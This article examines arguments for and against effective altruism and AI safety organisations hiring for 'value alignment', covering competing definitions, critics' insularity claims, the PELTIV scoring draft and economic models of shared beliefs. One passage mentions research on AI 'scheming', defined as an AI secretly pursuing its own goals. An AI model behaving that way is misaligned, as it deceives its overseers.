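# Critiques of "value alignment" as a hiring criterion in effective altruism and AI safety organisations

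## What "value alignment" means in hiring

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. Its members give money, choose careers and run organisations with that aim, across several causes. In a 2026 job advertisement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which works to grow and support the movement, lists global poverty, animal suffering and existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people in EA regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the most pressing of these risks, and EA donors and volunteers helped build a field of organisations that work on it. The field now includes research nonprofits, policy institutes, training providers and safety teams inside AI companies. Only some of the people who work in it call themselves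 effective altruists.

Many effective altruism (EA) and AI safety organisations prefer to hire people who share their values or their concern about existential risk. Insiders call such people "value-aligned", though AI researchers also use the term for the technical problem of giving an AI system the right goals. How employers apply this preference matters more as the field grows. In a career review online by August 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years. It also reports that at least one AI safety nonprofit, with about 40 staff, plans to double in size within a year.

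Critics of hiring for value alignment, chiefly the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp and an anonymous group writing as ConcernedEAs, argue that it leads to insularity, conformity and blind spots. Defenders answer that it protects an organisation's mission and helps colleagues trust one another. The two sides often mean different things by "value alignment".

### A term without an agreed definition

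People in EA often use "value-aligned" but seldom define it. In 2020 Cremer searched the public writing of EA's main organisations for a definition and found only inconsistent uses. CEA wanted a community of talented, value-aligned people who would switch to whichever cause was most valuable. In 2017 Nick Beckstead described CEA's leaders as value-aligned with Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, on helping EA grow. The philosopher William MacAskill, in another document, applied the idea to donors who share one's values and general worldview as well as one's preferred cause. A donor who wants EA to grow but thinks its worldview is mistaken would be aligned in Beckstead's sense but not in MacAskill's.

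Cremer's best guess was that people count as aligned once they adopt enough of the movement's common norms, from methods of reasoning to diet and donation habits, to pass some unstated threshold. On this account, the movement welcomes disagreement at the margins but holds disagreement about central matters against a person. Cremer relied on a handful of documents and personal experience, which are enough to show that usage varied but not how common each meaning was.

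In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell very roughly defined value alignment as the mix of personal values, attitudes and work habits that an organisation considers crucial to its impact. Under this definition, each employer decides which traits count. Speaking personally, the recruiter doubted that EA organisations care much more about alignment than other employers do, but thought that the values they look for are often stranger and harder to find.

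Three narrower meanings recur in the debate, and employers using different ones could judge the same applicant very differently. For example, a civil servant with fifteen years in technology regulation might fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want to spend the rest of their career preventing one. They might also reject utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, because they believe some acts are wrong whatever good they lead to.

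### Subscribing to EA orthodoxy

Critics give the term its most demanding meaning. In *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, an extract from their longer critique "Doing EA Better", ConcernedEAs say that insiders who call someone value-aligned typically mean that the person subscribes to "EA orthodoxy", not just that they want to do good. "EA orthodoxy" is the group's name for a package of views that EA's core institutions share and promote. The group lists eight main parts and says the list is incomplete. The right-hand column shows the answers the imagined civil servant might plausibly give.

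| Part of the package | What it amounts to | The civil servant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Trying to do the most good possible | Broadly agrees |
| Longtermism | Treating influence on the long-term future as a key moral priority, or the key one | Unsure; worries mainly about people alive now |
| Utilitarianism, usually "total" | Judging acts by the sum of well-being they produce | Rejects it |
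| Rationalist-derived epistemics | Holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in | Has never worked this way |
| Liberal-technocratic philanthropy | Improving the world through donors and experts, within liberal institutions | Trusts experts, would rather that governments led |
| Whig view of history | Reading history as, on the whole, a story of progress | Partly agrees |
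| ITN framework | Ranking causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness | Has not heard of it |
| Techno-Utopian Approach to existential risk | See below | Mostly disagrees |

The last item has several parts. It defines existential risk in terms of humanity's potential to fill the cosmos with enormous numbers of technologically advanced beings. Its method is to list the separate risks, estimate the probability that each causes a catastrophe within some period, and work on them largely one at a time, usually by technical means. ConcernedEAs also include a tendency towards technological determinism and a willingness to consider extreme actions when astronomical amounts of future value seem to be at stake.

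The civil servant scores badly, with only one clear yes in eight answers, despite worrying about exactly the danger that an AI safety organisation exists to reduce. ConcernedEAs define alignment as a matter of degree and name no pass mark, so the low score would not automatically exclude the candidate, but it would count against them if a rival held all of the views. The group's central complaint about the word is that hardly any of these views follow from the goal of doing the most good, so an employer who asks for "alignment" can unintentionally select for philosophy and politics.

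ConcernedEAs base their claim that employers use the word this way on their own familiarity with the community. They offer no interviews with hiring managers and no count of job advertisements. The commenter who argued hardest against their definition gave the claim some support. The commenter accepted that people often use "value-aligned" to mean agreement with EA orthodoxy, but complained that those people misuse the term.

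### The minimal definition

That commenter proposed a much thinner meaning. A person is value-aligned with effective altruism who meets two conditions:

1. The person places some value on benefits to others, and so would bear some personal cost to bring about a benefit in which they had no share.
2. The person believes that helping more is better than helping less.

Under the commenter's definition, value alignment doesn't depend on political or philosophical views. The commenter gave the example of a socialist who spends every day sabotaging shipments of foreign aid. This person would still be aligned if they believed that sabotage helps most and would change course if they learned otherwise.

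Our civil servant easily meets both conditions of the minimal definition, and so would nearly everyone else who applies, because the conditions exclude few people besides the wholly selfish. Neither condition mentions AI, so a doctor who has devoted a career to malaria and thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy also meets both. The minimal definition may well be the right account of what it takes to belong in EA, but an AI safety organisation that used it as a hiring criterion would need other criteria to choose between applicants.

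The two-condition definition also proved hard to keep minimal. One participant in the thread wanted to add truth-seeking. The proposer thought a constant effort to falsify one's own beliefs was too high a bar, and remarked that plenty of people in one field popular with EAs would fail it. Another participant noticed that the proposer's defence of the definition already relied on the ITN framework, which is part of the orthodoxy. In that defence, the socialist was supposed to switch to better causes after changing beliefs about the scale and tractability of various problems. But a revolutionary expects to achieve nothing for years and then a great deal at once, and EA's usual notion of tractability is poorly suited to such effects.

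The values on EA's own website fall somewhere in between. Another commenter on *What actually is “value-alignment”?* pointed out that the site lists prioritisation by scale, impartial altruism, open truth-seeking and a collaborative spirit. The civil servant might fall short on impartiality, which the site explains as giving everyone's interests equal weight, because a career in government rests on special duties to one country's citizens. The commenter compared the list with the published values of Cargill, Lockheed Martin and Shell, and suggested that values need to be more specific than this to guide behaviour.

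### Mission alignment

A third meaning is mission alignment, which is commitment to the goal of one particular organisation, whether or not the person belongs to the EA community. In *EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022), sawyer, a staff member of BERI, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, argues that hiring managers are right to want belief in the mission but wrong to assume that only effective altruists have it. People can think one organisation's work important "for different reasons, coming from totally different values", and have no view on the rest of EA. sawyer's personal example is a mild case, since sawyer joined BERI from outside the community but already identified with EA's values. The civil servant, who rejects one of the package's central doctrines, would be a harder case.

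How far EA alignment and mission alignment overlap depends on the organisation. A commenter on *Hiring non-EA Talent* (Nesic Skuratova, 2024), a post on the advantages and drawbacks of recruiting from outside the movement, said the overlap was nearly total for CEA, whose mission is to grow EA itself, but incidental for many other organisations. The commenter warned that where the overlap is incidental, apparent EA alignment is an unreliable guide to mission alignment and also tracks culture, thinking style, social network and class. A reply from the post's side accepted the point and explained that the post had started from community-building jobs, where the two nearly coincide.

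By this standard, the civil servant is a strong candidate for an AI policy institute and a poor one for CEA, so a single general "alignment" score could not reflect the candidate's fit at both.

Mission alignment can still be a demanding requirement. 80,000 Hours contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. MIRI has a detailed worldview and a theory of change that affect all of its work, while CSET covers many research areas and has less of a house view. Believing in the mission of an organisation like MIRI presumably means accepting many contested arguments about how AI will develop. Sharing a mission is then closer to subscribing to an orthodoxy, although that orthodoxy is specific to one organisation and need not include utilitarianism.

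### What employers ask for

Recent statements from AI safety employers mostly describe mission alignment. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to enter the field, spoke to more than ten hiring managers at technical research, policy and communications organisations. Its undated write-up was online by May 2026. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Because few applicants have five or more years in the field, the managers would accept a record of excellent work elsewhere instead, and mission alignment "helps bridge the gap". As evidence of mission alignment, they looked for people who could explain in their own terms why the work matters and who, ideally, had made career choices that reflected this conviction. They sought it partly because their organisations had fewer than 50 people and could not match the salaries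 at large technology companies.

The same write-up's profile of a policy lead, with direct experience of government and a strong network there, fits the civil servant and doesn't mention EA. The source has an interest in the result, because BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course as a signal of motivation that employers respect. A separate survey, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), gives that recommendation some support. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough AI context for someone talented or with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research. Policy experience was among the things they found hardest to recruit.

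The Google DeepMind team that works to reduce existential risks from AI states more exactly what a mission can include. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) put mission alignment first among the qualities they want, ahead of agency and teamwork. They define it as three beliefs: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, might come soon; that it creates unprecedented and potentially existential risks; and that "we have a responsibility to do something about it". They add that the team disagrees significantly about the details and the best plan. The civil servant would meet this test of mission, but could not do the team's work, which calls for engineers. Someone equally afraid of AI but certain that AGI was a century away would fail the test, because they would reject the first belief.

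Farquhar and Shah also admit that mission alignment is especially hard to judge from a CV, so they ask applicants for a short, plain note that includes a paragraph on why they want to join. They tell anyone without a visible history of work on extreme AI risks that it is "really important" to explain the change of direction. A short screening interview follows, then about four longer ones for a fairly small number of candidates. An employer commenting on *Organizations prioritising neat signals of EA alignment might systematically miss good candidates* had similarly concluded that it is better to ask about EA alignment directly than to infer it from a CV. Some of that employer's roles did not require EA alignment.

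The requirement varies with the job as well as the employer. Nesic Skuratova objects to the impulse to demand nine out of ten for "EAness" in every hire, and suggests that six or even three is enough for some posts. Someone planning the programme of an EA conference needs to know the community well, but someone designing the payroll system probably does not. 80,000 Hours likewise says that the bar for AI safety knowledge and motivation is lower in well-defined work such as building HR or IT systems. The bar is high for senior posts, and one expert told 80,000 Hours that they would trade several years of a candidate's management experience for the ability to stand in for the leadership on questions of strategy.

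The meanings begin to overlap in those senior posts. 80,000 Hours explains that experienced professionals often fail early because they have not shown that they understand an organisation's priorities or AI safety in general, which recruiters call a lack of "context". Applicants may also have to argue in a probabilistic and transparent style. Both demands have practical grounds, because the work offers little feedback to learn from. But the style closely resembles the rationalist epistemics on ConcernedEAs' list, and a capable regulator who fully shares the mission may still sound unaligned because they never needed to learn it.

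Applicants are aware of this criterion. BlueDot Impact's online panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists* included the question "am I EA-fluent enough" on its programme. Long involvement in EA does not guarantee that an applicant will pass. A recruiter who took part in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* had once applied to an organisation after nearly a decade of involvement, and learned a year later that the application had failed at the first review because its short answers showed too little evidence of alignment with effective altruism. The recruiter had not known to mention it.

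## The case against hiring for shared values

An employer who rejects good applicants for lack of alignment loses their skills. Critics worry more that an organisation full of people who agree will later make a mistake that nobody inside it notices. Cremer made this argument on the EA Forum in 2020, after about five years' experience of the movement, and ConcernedEAs built on it.

### How agreement could hide mistakes

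Cremer grants the employers' main point, that a team which already agrees on methods and priorities spends less time arguing about them. Colleagues who had to keep debating the merits of the scientific method would get little done. But people who agree on the things they have discussed probably also agree on things they haven't. Cremer calls some of these assumptions "mute", because the people who hold them don't realise they are assumptions. Others are "implicit", meaning that people know there are alternatives but have never examined them properly. Her tentative examples from EA include faith in technological fixes and the idea that it is elites who bring about change.

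Cremer argues that hiring reinforces agreement within EA. The leaders of its central organisations set priorities, fund projects and choose applicants. In her view, these leaders resembled one another from the start and often move between the same few organisations, so they tend to pick people who think as they do. She later gave a personal example in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). In 2018, as a biology undergraduate, she travelled to Oxford to interview with Alameda, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies went bankrupt in 2022. A central figure in EA had handpicked the candidates, all of them effective altruists.

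In Cremer's experience, people in EA admire intelligence and assume that leaders hold their positions because they are very intelligent. Someone puzzled by a leader's decision can't easily tell whether the decision is wrong or they have failed to understand it, and voicing the doubt could make them look slow. Minor criticism doesn't carry this risk, and it shows off the critic's ability to think while reassuring everyone that the movement is open to correction. Cremer also thinks that EAs trust their leaders most, ordinary members next and the average academic expert least. An outside expert's objection therefore gets a proper hearing only if some influential insider finds it plausible, and a homogeneous group contains few insiders who would.

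People who feel out of place leave or never apply. Cremer says that some readers of her draft recognised her description, and that the same impressions had led some people to leave EA or kept them from joining. Even when everyone means well, the absence of these people makes the remaining group more alike, narrows its idea of an aligned person, and makes the next round of hiring more selective. Errors then go uncorrected because nobody who remains disagrees strongly enough to insist on an investigation.

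Cremer accepts that too much variety can make a group dysfunctional, and she doesn't conclude that employers should ignore values. She asks EA to define value alignment and work out how much of it is useful. She criticises the movement for confusing efficiency with effectiveness, which differ because a team can move quickly towards a goal that turns out to be wrong.

The argument is stronger for work whose results are hard to measure. A charity that treats a disease can count its patients, so even a team that agrees about everything will eventually notice bad results. Someone trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe may never get such feedback. Employers cite this as a reason to hire people whose judgement they already trust, but Cremer thinks it makes disagreement between colleagues more valuable, because little else will correct their mistakes.

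### How alike are effective altruists?

Cremer's best data are on moral philosophy, where she compared several years of surveys of effective altruists with a survey of philosophers. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, and utilitarianism is one form of it. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, as our civil servant believes. Virtue ethics starts from good character.

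| Group | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAs, 2014 | 69% | 5% | 2% |
| EAs, 2015 | 69% | 5% | 3% |
| EAs, 2017 | 64% | 5% | 4% |
| EAs, 2019 | 81% | 7% | 3% |
| Philosophers | 23% | 18% | 25% |

This exaggerates the contrast a little, because about a third of the philosophers fall under none of the three headings. Even among the rest, only 35% are consequentialists, compared with 89% of the effective altruists in 2019.

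Cremer suggests that effective altruists might agree on consequentialism because it is true and they are better than philosophers at seeing it, or because of something else, such as pre-selection, a shared reading list or groupthink. Pre-selection could easily explain much of the agreement even if no employer selected for it, since a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract people who already judge acts by how much good they do. The surveys also cover members of the movement, most of whom presumably don't work for an EA organisation, so we can't infer from them what hiring managers select for.

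A moral theory is also only one part of how a person thinks. Cremer writes about cognitive homogeneity, meaning similarity in how a group's members think and what they assume. She found members of EA strikingly alike in their politics, reading and even mannerisms, but says that her own experience and the little data available are not enough to settle the matter.

### Five reviewers and one flaw

A simple calculation shows why similarity would matter if Cremer is right. Suppose that five people review a plan with a serious flaw, that each has a 0.3 probability of missing it, and that one objection is enough to stop the plan. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five miss the flaw is

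0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243,

or about 0.24%. If the five share one blind spot, so that whatever one misses they all miss, the probability is 30%. The other four reviewers have added nothing.

Real teams fall somewhere in between, but even a little similarity makes it much more likely that every reviewer misses the flaw. Suppose the reviewers succeed or fail as a block one time in ten and independently otherwise. The probability that the flaw gets through is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.00243, or about 3.2%, which is 13 times the figure for independent reviewers.

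The same arithmetic supports hiring one outsider. If an equally able person whose errors are independent replaces one of the five like-minded reviewers, the chance of missing the flaw falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Even an outsider who misses the flaw 60% of the time lowers it to 18%. But if the other four overrule the newcomer as someone who doesn't "get it", the chance returns to 30%, so Cremer's claims about deference matter as much as her claims about selection.

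The argument assumes, contestably, that people who share values are more likely to make the same mistakes. Two engineers who both want to prevent an AI catastrophe can make entirely different mistakes in their code. Shared beliefs are more dangerous, because if five reviewers are all sure that AGI is three years away, none of them may notice that a plan would be useless if AGI took fifteen. The assumption is therefore fairly plausible for an employer who selects for EA orthodoxy, which includes methods and factual beliefs, but quite weak for one who asks only that applicants care about other people. Mission alignment falls between the two, depending on how many beliefs the mission involves.

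Commitment might also make each reviewer more careful, but five reviewers with a completely shared blind spot would each need to cut their miss rate to 0.24% to do as well as the five independent reviewers.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has documented a small failure of roughly this kind. In *Mistakes we've made*, a list last updated in January 2024, CEA says that its EA Global conferences of 2015 and 2016 lacked strong content on animal advocacy, and that some members who worked on animals felt unvalued. It blames organisers who were not active in that area and did not seek enough advice. In 2017 CEA hired a consultant from animal advocacy, and from 2018 it used a panel of experts from several causes. The example supports Cremer's point about blind spots, but CEA dealt with the gap by taking advice, which suggests an easier remedy than changing whom to employ. CEA could do this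 because the people with a grievance were already part of the movement and could complain.

### "Democratising Risk"

"Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by Cremer and Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, mainly criticised the methods of existential risk research and the unrepresentative values behind them. Part of the argument also bears on who should do the work. As Cremer later summarised it for Vox, people around the world may not share Silicon Valley's idea of a good future, and they reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, so a fair decision process should take account of those disagreements.

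This adds a second objection to hiring for shared values. The 2020 argument was about mistakes, so a careful enough team could in principle answer it by making fewer. But if some choices about risk are political, a team whose members share one moral outlook would be poorly suited to make them, even if it never made a factual error. Cremer and Kemp want a better process as the remedy, however, and an organisation could consult people with other values, or let them decide, without hiring them.

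The paper's reception also gives some evidence that dissent can harm the people who voice it. Cremer says that some EAs urged the pair not to publish, fearing that donors would withdraw and the authors' institutions might not survive. According to ConcernedEAs' *Doing EA Better* (2023), the paper went through 27 revisions and almost as many reviewers, and some readers still called it harsh or uncharitable. The authors lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". About a dozen EAs wrote to Cremer privately to thank her for speaking up or to admit that they had been afraid to do so.

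People who write to a well-known critic are unlikely to be typical. The movement also didn't silence the paper. Leaders publicly called such work valuable, and the paper attracted 253 comments. Cremer complains that nothing changed afterwards. She also proposed reforms to MacAskill, including incentives to disagree with leaders, and says she failed to get any of them adopted. By her account, EA's readers often praised criticism and agreed with it, then did little. That fits her 2020 claim that errors go uncorrected better than her claim that critics keep quiet, although a leader might also have read the proposals carefully and thought them bad.

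### What ConcernedEAs want employers to do

ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better* in January 2023. Its ten or so contributors, most of whom work on existential risk, stayed anonymous for fear of losing funding and work. They accuse EA organisations, more directly than Cremer does, of often choosing highly aligned but inexperienced people over outside experts, and of treating alignment and seniority as expertise. They also say they have repeatedly seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because its authors were not aligned enough. Here too they rely on their own experience, and they invite doubtful readers to ask around.

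ConcernedEAs base their positive case on research into collective intelligence, which studies how well groups solve problems. They take this research to show that a group's composition and norms matter more than how rational its individual members are. They therefore argue that no individual is rational enough to replace real diversity. This includes the many people in EA who try to give weight to several moral theories at once, and who might think that this makes up for a lack of philosophers who actually hold the other theories.

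Several of their proposals deal with hiring:

- For research posts at middle and senior levels, employers should favour domain experts, even if that means passing over a prominent or highly aligned effective altruist.
- Employers should actively recruit people with heterodox views, so that a team has someone who can argue the other side and mean it.
- Previous involvement in EA should not be a condition of applying for specific roles, and advertisements should not assume that applicants call themselves effective altruists.
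- Employers should judge separately a candidate's suitability for the post, expertise, apparent intelligence, alignment with orthodoxy, seniority in the community, and wealth or power.

None of these reforms has an asterisk, which marks the ones proposed with less confidence. The first would help the civil servant, because a policy institute would give their experience more weight than a rival's fluency in EA ideas. The second could make rejecting utilitarianism an advantage.

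The proposals are less radical than the rest of the critique might suggest. ConcernedEAs accept that colleagues need somewhat similar beliefs to work together, though they see no immediate danger of too much diversity. They would hire people with little or no history in EA "providing that they care about doing the most good". That condition is still a test of values and is close to the minimal definition of alignment, so they object mainly to the other requirements employers add.

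Under the second proposal, an organisation that selects people for their unorthodox views would have to ask about those views, and applicants would soon learn which kinds of dissent employers like. It might also end up with a resident sceptic whose objections colleagues expect and therefore discount. ConcernedEAs partly anticipate this problem, saying that diversity does limited good while a uniform leadership still makes the decisions. They also want staff to have a say in strategy and hiring policy, which is a much larger change than a new person specification.

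### The PELTIV proposal

Cremer wrote in Vox that in 2019 she received a leaked draft circulating at CEA, in which some people in leadership positions were testing a score called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"). CEA staff were to score people who attended EA conferences and share a list of promising ones with 80,000 Hours. The draft had one table for potential donors and another for people who might work directly for EA.

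The dimensions of the PELTIV score included integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness, IQ and "being value-aligned". Candidates earned points for IQ only above 120, and a candidate with an average IQ of 100 would lose points. People working on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those working on AI or for EA organisations scored highest. The draft used real people as test cases. It equated 13 PELTIV points with 1,000 "pledge equivalents" or three million "aligned dollars", which made one point worth about 230,000 aligned dollars.

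Cremer says that the draft was plainly unfinished, with one table headed "crappy uncalibrated talent table". When she confronted the person behind it, he told her that the measure had been dropped and agreed that the community should hear about the experiment. She says the community never did. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has no entry on PELTIV in its list of mistakes, which it says is not exhaustive. CEA does admit there to a related mistake, which was to present its 2018 handbook as representing EA as a whole while giving far more space to AI than to any other cause.

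Commenters on the EA Forum disagreed about how bad the proposal was after Griffes posted the article there (Griffes (2023), *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*). One compared PELTIV to the contact databases that most charities and companies keep, in which Greenpeace, for example, might flag a student as a poor donor now but a good prospect later. Another doubted that such databases usually contain guesses about IQ, and asked CEA what it currently recorded about people and who could see it. A third thought measuring IQ was a stupid idea, but that anyone determined to do it should at least use a test.

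The database comparison explains why an organisation would keep such records, but it doesn't address the complaint about what the score rewarded. PELTIV put alignment, intelligence and choice of cause on one scale, which is close to the culture Cremer had described in 2020. It is much weaker evidence about hiring, because PELTIV was a way of finding prospects at conferences and nothing in Cremer's account suggests that anyone lost a job because of a low score.

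### A disputed rejection

The best-known individual complaint comes from JeremiahJohnson, who applied for a job at CEA. Another Forum user had praised CEA's work tests as more rigorous and realistic than any they had met at conventional employers. Johnson replied, in *All of JeremiahJohnson's Comments + Replies*, that CEA had run an extensive process and then ignored the results. By Johnson's account, CEA called Johnson's background a perfect fit and the application excellent, but rejected Johnson for not being "tightly value aligned". Johnson expected the job to go to someone with less skill and experience, and said that political campaigns staffed by "true believers" fail more often than those run by veterans because they don't value basic competence.

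The hiring manager disputed this reading of the decision in a reply on the thread. Johnson responded that if the manager had meant something else, the message was a poor way to communicate it, since the phrase "tightly aligned" appeared in the same sentence as the rejection. Another user then pointed out that the message's author was willing to publish it, and argued that if Johnson did not agree to that, onlookers would conclude that the original claim was an exaggeration.

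The reason for the rejection is unclear from the exchange, and applicants often read more into a polite refusal than its writer intended. Even if Johnson was right, CEA is an unusual example to use against hiring for value alignment, because believing in its mission is nearly the same as believing in EA. The same rejection would be harder to defend from an organisation that tests AI models.

### Insularity in AI safety

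AI safety has since become a field of its own, and it attracts similar criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, apparently written in 2025, describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and sometimes homes, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also at the centre of the network the article criticises.

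Some of the critics' examples look like correlated errors. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. They note that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers on scheming and already expected very powerful AI soon, and warn that this group may read too much into what it sees. This worry is more about shared beliefs than shared values. Other critics complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

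Much of this insularity would exist regardless of what employers asked about values. Until recently most academics regarded the field as fringe, and US federal agencies are still reluctant to fund it, so its founders turned to donors who shared their fears. Journals and conferences are too slow for people who think they have only a few years. The most capable models are inside companies, which restrict what their researchers publish.

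Convenience also affects who gets hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger from the internet needs checking, but "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". Altair was talking about acquaintance, not values. An employer who stopped asking about alignment but kept hiring acquaintances would probably end up with much the same team.

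## The case for hiring for shared values

Defenders of hiring for shared values argue that disagreement about goals also hampers an organisation's daily work, though they rarely claim that like-minded teams make no mistakes. Cremer partly agrees in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, accepting that alignment is efficient. Defenders add that an employer that ignores values may be unable to trust its staff, or may eventually lose control of the organisation's purpose.

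### Teams that disagree about the goal

John Halstead, a researcher who had written about climate change and critiqued GiveWell, defended alignment in a 2023 reply to *Doing EA Better*. Halstead had worked in organisations that mixed effective altruists with other people, and found this "much harder than if everyone were aligned, holding other things equal". Halstead argued that people who want to achieve something together must agree on many concrete things about the world as well as on an abstract aim. If one colleague thinks stopping AI progress would be good and another thinks it would be bad, they will struggle to get much done. Halstead allowed that they could bargain, each giving way on what mattered less to them.

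Two applicants rarely differ only in their values. Halstead's experience suggests that a team with mixed values has a drawback, but it doesn't show how much extra skill would make up for it. An AI policy institute might well put up with some arguments about the role of governments to get our civil servant's fifteen years of experience in how they work.

ConcernedEAs replied that they too wanted a balance, and that EA was far too close to one end of the range. Halstead answered that they really objected only to alignment on priorities they thought were wrong. If the priorities are right, agreeing on them is good. This is a fair reply to the parts of *Doing EA Better* that attack particular EA beliefs, but it doesn't answer Cremer's question of how a team that agrees on its priorities would find out that they were wrong.

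### An economic model of agreement

Economists have studied the same trade-off in ordinary companies. Van den Steen's *Culture Clash* (2010) uses a theory of corporate culture to explain what happens when firms with different cultures merge. In this theory, culture means shared beliefs and values, and two employees who both want the firm to succeed can still sincerely disagree about how. Van den Steen shows that shared beliefs lead to more delegation, effort, satisfaction and communication, faster coordination, less monitoring, and less time spent lobbying one another. But people with shared beliefs also experiment less and gather less information.

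A simplified example shows why the benefits of hiring for shared values come with costs. Suppose exactly one of two plans, A and B, will work, and a manager is 80% sure it is A. One analyst agrees with the manager. Another gives A only a 30% chance and so prefers B.

The first analyst would pick A, which the manager thinks has an 80% chance of success, while the second would pick B, which the manager thinks has a 20% chance. The manager can therefore delegate the choice to the first analyst but has reason to overrule or closely supervise the second.

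Overruling the second analyst has its own cost. Suppose that effort *e* adds *e* to the value of the result if the plan works and nothing if it fails, and that making the effort costs the analyst *e*²/2. An analyst who thinks the plan will work with probability *p* chooses *e* to maximise

*pe* − *e*²/2,

and the best choice is *e* = *p*. Working on plan A, the first analyst puts in 0.8 and the second only 0.3. Both are equally able and equally keen to succeed, but the second thinks the work is probably futile.

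Now suppose the manager could run a test that would reveal the right plan. With the first analyst, the team will choose A anyway, so the manager expects the test to raise the chance of success from 80% to 100%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the second analyst is about to choose B, the manager expects the test to raise it from 20% to 100%, a gain of 80 points. Even if running the test reduced the chance of success by 50 points, it would be worth doing to settle the disagreement, but the team that agreed would never run it. Two people who both favour A also have little reason to try B, so they may stop experimenting.

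None of these calculations depends on which plan works. If A's true chance is 40%, the test was worth 60 points and the like-minded team was wrong to skip it. Its members will trust each other and work hard, but they will still fail six times in ten. If A's true chance is 80%, the test was worth only 20 points and the team was right to save its money. Agreement is therefore most valuable when a team's shared beliefs are about right, but it is most dangerous when the team is overconfident.

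This supports Halstead on coordination and Cremer on neglected evidence, although a theory can't establish which effect is larger in a real organisation. It also creates a difficulty for moderates on both sides, because the benefits in the example come from agreeing about which plan will work. Hiring by the minimal definition of value alignment, which requires only that people care about helping others, would not provide those benefits. An employer who wants them needs staff who share some of the contested beliefs that ConcernedEAs object to.

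### Work that is hard to check

Shared goals also matter when an employer can't easily tell good work from bad. A trading firm can pay traders according to how much money each one makes, but an organisation that studies which problems matter most for the long-term future has no such figure. A researcher there could spend a year on whatever they most enjoyed, or write what the director hoped to read, and the report might look much the same. The employer therefore has to rely partly on the researcher wanting to find the right answer.

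Ben Kuhn extended this argument to growing organisations. Another commenter on the EA Forum had observed that Coca-Cola doesn't look for a deep love of sugary drinks when it hires. Kuhn replied that organisations often become dysfunctional as they grow because employees do things that help themselves and harm the whole. They fudge numbers to look successful, ask for staff they don't need, or take short-term gains because they expect to leave before the damage shows. Kuhn considered hiring mission-aligned people one of the best checks on such behaviour, but didn't think they had to be effective altruists. Kuhn said that the company Wave mostly hired people who shared its mission but didn't belong to the EA community. For organisations with more "hardcore EA" missions, Kuhn doubted that looking outside the community would add many applicants.

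The argument is plausible, but it is no easier for an interviewer to judge a candidate's motives than for a director to judge the quality of priorities research. A commenter on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* warned that people sometimes confuse an employee who sincerely tries to do the job well with one who says they care about the mission but does nothing. Kuhn's check works only if employers can tell the two apart.

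Organisations tend strongly towards shared beliefs and preferences, but their members have to infer one another's beliefs from behaviour. *Birds of a Feather* (Li and Van den Steen, 2020) shows that this combination produces social norms, and that people may enforce a norm even when they disagree with it. In an AI safety organisation, for example, someone who privately doubted that AGI was close might criticise another doubter to avoid looking like one. Colleagues would then overestimate how much they agreed. So the more an employer rewards alignment, the less it can infer about people's beliefs from behaviour that appears aligned.

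### Who controls the organisation

ConcernedEAs want EA organisations to hire more outside experts and to give staff more say in strategy. A commenter on *Doing EA Better* argued that these proposals conflict, because an organisation that hires many non-EAs and lets them control it is no longer an EA organisation. The objection is weaker where the mission is narrower. For example, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities could still do what its founders intended with no effective altruists on its staff.

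Defenders of hiring for shared values are especially reluctant to compromise on board members, because a nonprofit's board has full legal control over it. In 2023, after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's companies, EA Forum users argued about who should sit on the board of Effective Ventures, the federation that included CEA. One participant said that EA organisations would not remain EA organisations for long if people without much dedication to EA's values controlled them. This participant wanted most board members to understand the principles deeply and be willing to act on them, but was happy for a minority to be less dedicated. They considered belonging to the EA community only a rough sign of such commitment. They gave the example of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, which they said would not appoint directors who doubted that climate change was the world's biggest problem.

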